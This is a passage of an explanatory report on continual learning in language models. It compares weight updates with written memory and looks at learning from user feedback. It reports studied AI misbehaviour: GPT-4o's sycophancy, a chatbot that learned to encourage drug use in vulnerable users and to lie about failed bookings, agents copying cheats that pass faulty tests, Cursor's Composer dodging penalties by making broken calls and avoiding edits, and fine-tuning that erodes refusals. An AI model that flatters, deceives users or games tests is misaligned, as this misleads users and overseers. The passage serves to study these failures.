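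Loss of plasticity is also easy to miss in the language-model experiments because their task sequences are short. A sequence of three skills is not enough to reveal a decline that took thousands of tasks to develop in smaller networks.

### The forecasts for 2026

Dwarkesh Patel expected no solution for years, while Sholto Douglas expected one within 2026, and each view had prominent supporters. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning was a bottleneck. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said his company had evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five big papers away from a solution.

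As of early December 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models still have fixed weights. If "solved" means that a leading model learns from its users by changing its own weights, Douglas's forecast has almost certainly failed. The forecast looks better if long contexts, written notes and frequent new versions count. Composer learns from its users' reactions every few hours, and a programmer may not care that each version is frozen. Douglas didn't specify a test, so both readings have some support.

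Amodei gave no date, and the research of 2026 fits his remark fairly well. Self-distillation, a simple method, removed most of the forgetting in experiments, and the November paper shows that a model can improve itself by editing its own weights. But neither result shows that the problem is easy at the scale of a flagship model. Patel's forecast covers several years, so it is too early to judge. Ke Sun, one of FAME's lead researchers, told Leiphone that larger models and regular retraining can ease forgetting for now, but repeating the whole pipeline each time won't scale to superintelligence.

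The lack of a released product is also weak evidence about what is possible. Developers may have unpublished methods, or may hold back a working model because it would be hard to test. Transformer notes that if a model learned from every piece of user feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. Frozen weights protect against this without extra work.

### What would show that the problem is solved

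The longest of these language-model sequences run to 1,000 facts or 1,824 passages in a model with 1.3 billion weights. Experiments with larger models have been shorter, with three skills at 7 billion weights and eight editing sessions at 27 billion. Length matters because small losses can compound. In the chemistry experiment, self-distillation lowered the model's average score on old abilities by about 1.5%. If each of 100 updates lowered the score by the same proportion, only 22% of the original would remain. The tool-use training lowered the score by about 0.15%, which is probably within the noise, and 100 such updates would leave 86%. Losses may not accumulate so steadily, and in the three-skill sequence they didn't visibly do so. Choosing between these extrapolations requires running the longer experiment.

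Storage could be a bigger obstacle than computation, since developers can handle two and a half times the computation of fine-tuning on modest amounts of data. Keeping a separate copy of a 27-billion-weight model for each user takes about 54 gigabytes per person at two bytes per weight, or 54 petabytes for a million users. In Lin and colleagues' design, 500 updated memory slots take up about one megabyte. Sharing one set of weights among all users takes little storage, but then what the model learns from one user affects all the others.

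A convincing test would take a model about as capable as the current flagship models and let it learn from real work for several months, through thousands of updates. Nobody would sort the work into tasks or prepare the training data. Under Liu's similar standard, a system should gather its own data from new experiences and work out what problem it is solving, without overwriting old memories. At intervals, testers would measure what the model had learned that week, what it still knew from the first week, and how it did on a broad range of older abilities. They would report the worst losses as well as the average, since the average would have hidden the drop in instruction-following. They would also check whether the model learned as quickly in the last month as in the first, to detect any loss of plasticity.

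The test would need to compare the continually updated model with two others. The first is a model that its developer periodically retrains on all the old and new data together, which shows how much the updated model could have kept. The second is the original model with its weights frozen and a good written memory. If the frozen model did just as well, updating the weights might not be worth the trouble, even if the updated model passed every test of forgetting.

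## Can written memory do the job of weight updates?

Written memory is already widely used. ChatGPT and Claude turn conversations into notes and read them in later ones, and coding agents keep files of instructions between sessions. The model's weights stay frozen, so new lessons can't overwrite what it learned in training. It is less clear how far these notes and files can replace weight updates.

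The agent in *CLIN* (2023) was an early success. It improved at simulated science tasks, such as growing a plant, from one attempt to the next without any change to its weights. Lessons from earlier tasks also raised its first-attempt score on new ones by 13 points. *StreamBench* (2024) found that agents improved consistently when they stored their correct answers, but that telling them about their wrong answers sometimes made them worse. This complicates using memory for correction, which starts from errors.

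### One correction, from note to action

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to reword an error message. The agent edits a file that another program generates, and the next build overwrites the change. The programmer explains that the wording comes from a template.

To keep this lesson, the agent first has to write a useful note. "Never edit files in this folder by hand, because the build regenerates them" would help with many later tasks, while "The error message is in the template" would help only with that message. The agent then has to store the note where a later session will find it. Many coding agents load a file called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md at the start of every session, so the agent will see a note there in all later sessions on the project. Longer instructions, such as how to run the generator, can go into a skill, a folder that the agent opens only when a task seems to need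 it.

A week later, someone asks for a different change in the same folder. The agent has to retrieve the skill, even though the request doesn't mention templates, and then follow it instead of making the obvious edit. If writing, storing, retrieving and following each succeed nine times out of ten, the correction works about 66% of the time.

*When Memories Get Good*, a LessWrong post about what it calls "prosaic" continual learning, points out that writing the note is hard because a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not, and guess how the copy will react to the note. Models also differ in how well they ignore notes that don't apply. In the post's example, Claude ignores an irrelevant note about an apple, while Kimi K2.5 always brings it up.

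Agents can also fail to use their notes well. *From Memory to Guide* (2026) tested Composer (unrelated to Cursor's model of the same name), a system that guides OpenAI's Codex agent with stored skills while it works. On four long programming tasks, Codex's work passed 37.1% of checks with Composer, compared with 29.9% when Codex used skill files in the ordinary way.

### How much agents learn from their own records

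A strong model may do well on the last task in a series for the same reason that it did well on the first, so a rising score doesn't prove that it learned anything. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each system both with its history and without it. They measure

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

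The benchmark has 301 tasks in six sequences. Agents fix issues in one codebase, map radio transmitters, forecast furniture sales, estimate patients' survival from a series of clinical studies, play poker against opponents with fixed habits, and answer questions about a database with cryptic labels. Each sequence has a hidden structure that an agent can discover only through experience. On the database questions, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code averaged about 0.55 out of 1 with its history and 0.21 without it.

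The table gives the average gain over all six sequences for some of the 12 systems. "Full history" means the whole record stays in the model's context. With a notepad, the model keeps rewriting its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each task.

| System | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
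| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as the full history did, and the margins of error were between 6 and 9 points. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page has somewhat different figures, which put Mem0 ahead by 22.4% to 18.9% and double the gain of GPT-5.4's notepad. Keeping the full history also becomes impossible eventually. The sequences have between 12 and 120 tasks, whereas an assistant that worked for a year would fill any current context window. It seems safer to conclude that even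 the best system captured only about a quarter of the available improvement.

These models are also several generations old. In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems, and the newest model among them was Claude Opus 4.7, from April. In another benchmark, *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), agents work through five sequences of 100 tasks and may revise their own skill files after each one. Stronger models benefited more reliably than weaker ones from maintaining these files, which suggests that written memory will improve as models do. But in October, the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a large test based on realistic office work, still found continual learning to be a key challenge for the software that runs current agents.

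*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the benefit of memory depends on the order and content of the tasks. It compared "compositional" sequences, where the solution to an early task is part of a later one, with "naive" sequences, where earlier work may not help. The tasks covered coding, research and reasoning. Good and bad memory designs differed clearly on the compositional sequences but hardly at all on the naive ones. On naive sequences and separate held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. A third-party listing of the paper's best coding results gives an accuracy of 66.7% for a compositional sequence and 44.5% for a naive one. The listing has no scores for agents without memory, so readers can't tell from it how much of the difference was due to memory.

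### Notes that make an agent worse

In Continual Learning Bench, the most striking case of notes hurting performance was poker. The opponent changes several times during the 120 hands, and may call every bet, bet aggressively or fold too easily. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) over the whole sequence with a notepad, and 317 with no memory. It did slightly better with its full history than with no memory, so the notes were probably the problem, since advice on how to beat one opponent can lose money against the next.

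Halfway through the database questions, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes false. Asawa and colleagues also found that agents commonly kept early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

Another agent revised its beliefs too readily. It decided that its sales forecast for a bed frame in New York was too high, so it predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. When its score fell from 0.945 to 0.936, it decided that the new forecast was too low and predicted that sales would grow by 16% a year, from 321 to 580. The agent had let one score, for a forecast of 75 figures, outweigh its knowledge of long-term demand.

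An agent can also have the right information and not use it. In the fifteenth clinical study, one agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, 28 of which depended on variables that the study had not measured. The agent had seen such variables in earlier studies, but it decided that these groups "don't apply here" and gave the same estimate for all 28.

Asawa and colleagues divide the gain into two parts to separate such failures. Stability is the gain on the first task after conditions change, when an agent can rely only on its old lessons, and plasticity is the gain on the tasks that follow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history carried almost nothing over from one set of conditions to the next. So freezing the weights does not remove the stability-plasticity dilemma, because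 an agent that learns from text still has to decide when an old lesson applies.

### Whether context is enough

*When Memories Get Good* argues that written memory could cover most jobs without any breakthrough in updating weights. The model would keep short notes permanently in its context and write longer documentation to disk, which it could consult later. In the post's example, a model has a context of a million tokens, needs half of it for the current task, and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each of ten tasks a day. The notes would take 50 days to fill the other half. By then the developer may well have released a better model, which would inherit the notes and compress them.

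Written memory has an advantage over weight updates because notes carry over to a new model. A company that trained its own copy of a model on its work would have to repeat the training whenever it switched models, whereas it can give the new model a folder of notes in a minute. Separate weights for each customer would also make it harder to serve many people efficiently at once.

The post attributes the poor results so far to models not yet being good at writing and using notes, and it proposes training them to do both. A model would finish a task and write its notes, and a fresh copy would then attempt the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones with those notes in its context. The reward would be the combined score, minus a penalty for length. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore a note. The author had not tested this, and acknowledges that the training might produce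 notes too dense for people to read easily.

Samuel Knoche is less sure that notes can replace weight updates. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, he writes that models have a vast memory in their weights and another in their context, but no way to move what is in the context into the weights. He compares them to people with anterograde amnesia, who can follow a complicated conversation but forget it by the next day and rely on diaries. Knoche grants that a workaround may be enough, since aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. But he suspects that learning in context only recombines ideas the model already has, while changing the weights could create new ones.

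One experiment that Knoche describes supports him. Nested Learning, a Google paper, had models learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model that learned from its context lost much of the first language after learning the second. Models with Nested Learning's faster and slower layers kept more of it, and the best of them did almost as well as a model that had learned only one language.

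In the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Steven Byrnes raises a more specific objection, which is that he expects textbooks in the context to fail to teach a model linear algebra. A language model produces each token by passing its context through a fixed number of layers. A model new to the subject has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors, so the later layers have to build on what the earlier ones computed. Byrnes argues that a deep subject needs more such steps than there are layers. After each token, the model starts again with the same weights and looks at its own notes "with fresh eyes".

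Byrnes's critic in the discussion replied that a model can get around the limit by writing. Once it has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation that its early layers can absorb quickly, and then continue from there. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that suit it. Byrnes answered that the textbook already contains explanations, and that a woman who sent her notes back in time would not spare her younger self the weeks of study. They disagree about whether any text could convey a deep new subject to a model in one pass through its layers. The critic also doubted that this matters much in practice, because even AI research may need few ideas that deep.

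The benchmarks don't show whether written memory can do the job of weight updates. When an agent learns that a column called "vrf" records verified purchases, it learns a new fact made of familiar concepts. Much of the learning in office work is probably of this kind.

Another participant mentioned a possible compromise, a method from Sakana AI called Doc-to-LoRA. A separate network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of added weights for the language model, without the usual training. This provides the kind of path from context to weights that Knoche found missing. Byrnes called the idea cool but didn't think it was continual learning in his sense.

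### Written corrections to values

Suppose the health assistant's developer gives it a note: "Do not tell users that a symptom is harmless unless the facts support it." Byrnes's objection has little force here. The model already learned the concept of false reassurance from the human writing in its training data, so the note only has to refer to it. The objection would matter more in the situations that worry Spizzirri, where people have not yet formed the moral concept that the system needs.

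A written correction can also reach every copy of the assistant within minutes, and the developer can delete it just as quickly if it does harm. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that, because the update is readable, a filter can check what an agent stored as well as what it saw.

However, the assistant may not retrieve the note. If it filed the lesson under chest pain, the lesson may not come up when a user asks about a changing mole. The developer can put the note in the standing instructions, which load every time, but a general assistant would need many such notes because it has many values that could go wrong in many situations. A long list of notes would bring back the problem of Kimi and the apple.

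Even if the assistant reads the note, it may not follow it, because training left the habit of reassurance in its weights. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a run went on. Anyone who runs the same model without the file gets the old habit back. Knoche mentions in a footnote that people with amnesia can still get better at skills such as tracing a shape in a mirror, without remembering that they ever practised. A model with frozen weights can't improve this way. If honesty is more like a skill than a fact, a note may be a poor substitute for practice.

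The assistant may also store a false lesson. For example, a worried user might thank it for its reassurance, and it might record that reassurance helps, but three weeks later the user is in hospital. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) describes a safeguard for business agents, in which the component that manages the memory can check the company's systems before it saves a lesson. That would catch a false belief about a database but not the false lesson about reassurance, because no system has a record of the hospital stay when the assistant writes the note. If all copies share a memory, the false lesson also reaches them as quickly as a true one.

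### Testing a note beyond its own wording

A correction to a value should also change the model's behavior in situations that nobody listed. Testing whether a written note can do this requires a narrow note. A note that forbids all false reassurance already covers every case, so obeying it would show only that the model follows instructions.

*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) provides a useful test design. Each of its 56 test episodes gives an agent something to remember, introduces a controlled disturbance, adds ordinary conversation as filler, and then checks several aspects of the agent's behaviour. Researchers could apply this design to a model that has been shown to give false reassurance habitually. They would correct the model in a single case of chest pain and let it write its own note. One comparison group would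 get no note, and another would get an unrelated note of the same length and tone, to check whether any solemn text makes the model more careful. The researchers would also train the weights of another copy on the same correction.

After a few dozen unrelated conversations, every group would face the same new cases. Some would involve chest pain, some would involve other symptoms, and some would have nothing to do with health, such as a user who hopes to hear that a weak business plan is sound. Reassurance should be the right response in some cases, to distinguish a model that has become more honest from one that alarms everyone.

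Suppose the uncorrected model gives false reassurance 20% of the time in every setting. If the note reduces this to 2% for chest pain but leaves it at 20% elsewhere, the model has learned a rule about chest pain. If the rate also falls to 10% for business plans, and the model still gives justified reassurance as often as before, the note has changed the model's behavior well beyond what the note says. About 200 conversations in each group and setting would be enough to detect a fall from 20% to 10% four times out of five.

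The researchers should record whether the model retrieved the note in each conversation, and repeat the test with the note placed directly in the context. This would separate a failure to retrieve the note from a failure to apply it. They should also delete the note at the end. If the habit returns, the correction was only in the note. The model might behave better because it recognises a test, but all the groups would face the same cases, so this should affect the raw scores more than the comparison between groups.

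The most informative comparison would be between the note and the weight update. Existing results suggest that a weight update may affect behavior more broadly than a note does. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can have wide effects, while Shu and colleagues found that written memory often helped little on held-out tasks. They measured skills, though, and values may not follow the same pattern. If values do, a note would be enough to correct a fault that somebody can describe, but changing a deeper habit would still take training.

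## Do signals from use teach the right values?

Someone or something has to identify what went wrong before a correction can be stored in a note or in the weights. Most systems that learn from use leave this to their users, whose ratings, replies and choices are plentiful and easy to collect. In April 2025, OpenAI found that this kind of feedback can be badly misleading.

### The GPT-4o update

That month OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tended to please people even when it should have disagreed with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

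OpenAI trains its models against several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed.

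The model generally did well in tests before release, but none measured sycophancy, which OpenAI's own Model Spec discourages. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted a small trial with real users, which had gone well. That trial was a poor check for sycophancy because one of its measures was thumbs-up ratings, and a model trained to get them was likely to pass.

OpenAI began the release on a Thursday and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. This quick correction depended on people willing to overrule the ratings. A system that retrained itself every night on the same ratings might have become more sycophantic over those days.

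In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block releases over faults in behaviour even when the numbers looked good.

### An accurate reward model can still mislead

Meta ran an experiment that better isolates the effect of user reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which differed only in how much the training rewarded "Love" reactions, the hearts users can give answers from Meta's assistant. Only about 1 answer in 1,000 gets a heart, so the researchers first trained a reward model, a separate network that predicts how likely an answer is to get one. They then trained the assistant to score well on this prediction as well as on helpfulness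 and safety, and tested all three versions on live users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a friendly chat, and messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as others to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every reply, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The 28% increase in hearts amounts to about one extra heart for every 3,600 answers, which seems too small to justify a 16% loss of helpfulness.

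Before it was used in training, the reward model had predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained directly for hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users gave. Training on it did produce more hearts, as predicted. But the correlation could not show whether hearts would still go to helpful answers once a model was trained to get them.

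A reward model can fail in this way even when it aims at the right target. Suppose the health assistant gives three kinds of answer, and a reward model tries to estimate how good each one is for the user, on a scale from 0 to 10. (The numbers are invented.)

| Answer | Share of answers now | True value | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful advice | 60% | 8 | 8 |
| Vague advice | 39.9% | 5 | 5 |
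| Reassurance that cites an invented study | 0.1% | 0 | 10 |

The reward model is exactly right about 99.9% of the answers, and its average error is 0.1% × 10 = 0.01 points. But training the assistant to maximise the reward model's score will make it cite invented studies every time. The true value of its answers then falls from an average of 6.8 to 0. Careful advice has a true value of 8, so the regret is 8 points per answer. The average error is low because the current assistant rarely gives the answers that the reward model misjudges, but training makes those answers more common.

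*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) used experiments to compare the accuracy of reward models with the results of training policies against them, and found that accuracy alone may not be enough to predict how far the training goes wrong.

Developers usually limit how far one round of training can move a model, and this helps. If no answer may become more than ten times as common in a round, then after the first round 1% of the assistant's answers cite invented studies and the other 99% can be careful advice, so the true average rises to 7.9. But if each new version becomes the starting point for the next round, the share citing invented studies grows to 10% and then 100%, and the true average falls to 7.2 and then 0, even though the reward model's score rises in every round.

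A developer who compared the reward model with real outcomes after each round would see its average error grow from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 1, and could stop training. A system that keeps learning therefore needs fresh judgements of what its answers did for people, about as often as it updates.

### When users reward the wrong thing

Some users reward bad advice more readily than others, and a model can learn to tell them apart. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as wanting to take drugs. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see this. The researchers repeatedly trained the model on the users' ratings and then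 let it talk to more users.

The model behaved almost entirely well at the start, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and telling people that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from background information and encouraged only them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently gets the model the best possible score from both, so training on the ratings does not discourage it.

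Two obvious fixes did not work well. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, though it improved the model's results on safety benchmarks. Filtering out conversations that another model considered harmful helped more, but in the booking setting the model replaced its lies with subtler discouragement, such as asking people whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

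The researchers simulated all the users and decided how they would rate. The experiment therefore shows that training can find vulnerable users if they exist, but not how common they are.

Later work makes the result look less inevitable. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models with between half a billion and 14 billion weights. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited vulnerable users less (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84). When users asked a general chatbot whether to try something harmful for the first time, larger models exploited them more (+0.81). The researchers traced the reversal to features such as whether the instructions cast the model as a therapist and whether it had to infer from a user's writing that the user wanted validation.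 Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would behave harmfully.

The training method also mattered. Williams and colleagues selected the best-rated and worst-rated conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful answer could enter the training if it pleased someone. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same message. This method mostly reinforces what a model already tends to do, and they found that it preserved some of the model's earlier safety training. Larger models in the therapy setting also learned harmless ways to get high ratings, since even users who want the wrong advice respond to other qualities of an answer, such as its tone.

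Asking users for ratings after the outcome is known, or after it has been simulated as in *RLHS*, would remove some of the incentive for a chatbot to give pleasing but false answers. For example, a user who has been turned away at the airport will not give a high rating to a chatbot that told her the booking went through.

Delay does not help when the user gets what she wanted and somebody else is harmed. In *OpenClaw-RL*, for example, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a homework agent with a simulated student who asked for revisions whenever bold text, numbered lists or boxed results made an answer look AI-written. A judge model used each of her replies to score the agent's answer and, if the reply contained a correction, to produce a hint about what the agent should have written. They then used the scores and hints to update the agent's weights. It took about 19 sessions on average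 before the agent reliably used the style she wanted in its first answer of a session.

It needed only about 12 when the same model also learned from a simulated teaching assistant, who used it to grade the homework, and a simulated teacher, who used it to write comments. The teacher wanted warm comments, with phrases such as "well done!" The three users were satisfied, and their reactions trained one model to write the homework, grade it and praise it. None of those reactions indicated that the student had not done the work. Wang and colleagues were testing how fast an agent could adapt to its users, and it adapted quickly. They did not test whether it became more willing to deceive people in other settings.

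Users can also mislead a model on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studies how people with no special access could plant knowledge in a model shared by all users just by rating its answers.

The evidence that people simply prefer flattery is weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers. In one, HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was the correct response.

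The collections differ more when the user is wrong. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena's voters are users of an open website, whereas Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study how values vary. Developers can probably get a better signal by changing whom they ask and how they ask.

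Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that written memory can cause sycophancy without any training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's memory worsen GPT-4o's sycophancy in some cases.

### Learning from a teammate's results

An agent can also learn from what happened to other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on teams of AI agents that shared a record of one another's work. All the models had frozen weights. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and together they involved 20,111 agents.

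Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code to pass particular tests, and to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of the first cheats came from telling agents, in one sentence of the instructions, that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated.

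Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat, adding that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. This cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them (34%) still cheated. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. That is a little too strong, since 34% is far below 94%, but 34% is still about five times the rate for agents working alone.

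The likely reason is that the code in a recorded cheat still shows the next agent how to cheat, even when a rejection label suggests that cheating is not allowed. Reinforcement learning would make a rejected attempt less likely to recur, but a written record only adds the attempt to what the next agent reads, and leaves the agent to draw the right lesson. An organisation that wants its agents to learn from past mistakes may do better to store a description of the mistake without the working code, though Vaid did not test this.

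Timing also mattered for warnings. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. The health assistant could run into the same problem if its copies shared a file of answers that users had liked. A single well-rated answer that gave false reassurance would show the other copies that such answers were acceptable and how to write them.

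The effect of seeing an accepted cheat did not last long once the record was gone. When agents moved to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first problem also had an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from one planted cheater to 30% of agents in a few rounds, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Nobody knows yet whether accepted cheats would do lasting damage if they entered a permanent memory or a training set.

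Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy the cheats. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, so a model can see the same record and still follow the rule. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model did. The experiments also covered only programming problems with one faulty test.

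### Why coding tools get better signals

Learning from use has worked best in programming. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training it on which suggestions people accept. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

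0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when it expects at least a 25% chance of success. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that 28% is a relative increase, people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while seeing far fewer bad ones.

A programmer's response to a suggestion is a good signal because she sees the suggestion beside the code she is writing, knows what she wants, and will have to deal with the result herself. She accepts or rejects each suggestion within seconds, so Cursor doesn't have to guess what silence means, as a developer who relies on complaints does. With Cursor's Composer, the signal also includes whether an edit stays in the code, which gives some mistakes time to show. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes evaluating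 Copilot models by whether their code builds and passes tests, as well as by how people use them.

Composer still learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor at first threw out training examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Cursor intended Tab to earn zero reward when it made no suggestion, but a similar incentive was a flaw in Composer's training. A health assistant penalized only for wrong answers might likewise learn to stop answering.

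Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to pull off with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done notice when it isn't done. This is plausible for a missing edit, but less so for a security hole in code that otherwise works. GPT-4o's trial users also seemed to like the version that flattered them. Learning from use seems to go well when the people judging the output can see the fault and have a reason to mind it.

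### How to test a signal about values

Honesty in the health assistant is harder to train for than good code suggestions, but its developer could learn a lot about a signal before training on it. She could start with pairs of answers where doctors know which is better, and check which one users prefer. She should look separately at cases where the user's own belief was wrong, because that is where flattery and good advice differ. Users might prefer agreeable answers only slightly overall but strongly in those cases, as they did in Chatbot Arena.

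She also needs to know how things turned out. Instead of waiting for complaints, she could contact a random sample of users after three weeks. If 2% of conversations did harm, a sample of 1,000 would include about 20 harmful ones. If an update doubled that rate, comparing samples of 1,000 from before and after would detect the change about three times in four. Some users will never find out that the advice was bad, so doctors would have to review part of the sample. Where answers affect other people, as in the homework case, someone has to represent their interests too. The developer should not train on this sample, because it would then stop being an independent check.

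She could also train several copies of the assistant with increasing weight on the signal, as Meta did with hearts, and judge them all by the outcomes in the follow-up sample. If the score keeps rising but the outcomes get worse beyond some weight, she can trust the signal only up to that weight. Each copy should also answer the same medical question from users who differ only in how anxious or eager for approval they sound. A random sample of 500 conversations would include only about ten users from a vulnerable 2%, so she would have to write these cases deliberately. A few testers could rate answers dishonestly to see whether they can change the answers other people get.

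A good result would apply only to the model she tested. Eshuijs and colleagues found that increasing model size made exploitation less likely in one setting and more likely in another, so she would have to repeat the tests for a stronger model. Waiting for the follow-up also limits how often she can safely update the assistant, as waiting for late complaints would. She could let it learn facts such as drug names every night and wait for the follow-up before changing how readily it reassures people, if she could keep the two kinds of learning separate.

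## Do trained values survive further learning?

Suppose the developer finds a good signal and uses it to teach the health assistant honesty. The assistant still has to learn other things, such as new drug names and clinic procedures, and any of those updates could change the weights its honesty depends on. Most experiments on this problem measure whether a model still refuses to help with crimes and violence. Refusals are easy to count, but a model could keep refusing such requests while becoming less honest.

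### Harmless data and lost refusals

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects safety training. They first trained a model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sounded harmful. They then fine-tuned it on one of three ordinary tasks: solving maths problems, judging whether film reviews were positive, or writing Python code. In a second set of runs, they poisoned the fine-tuning data by making a tenth of it harmful requests with compliant answers. Afterwards they measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests the model complied with.

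LLaMA2-7B complied with 66% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on nothing but maths problems. Alssum and colleagues regard this as catastrophic forgetting, with safety as the first task and maths as the second. They therefore tried six methods from continual learning research:

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered for safety.
- Learning without forgetting (LwF) keeps the network's internal response to the customer's data close to that of the safety-trained model.
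- A-GEM compares each update with stored safety examples and removes the part that would make the model worse on them.
- Refresh learning replays stored safety examples and adds a small step of deliberate unlearning before each update.
- MagMax merges the models from the two stages of training, keeping whichever change to each weight was larger.
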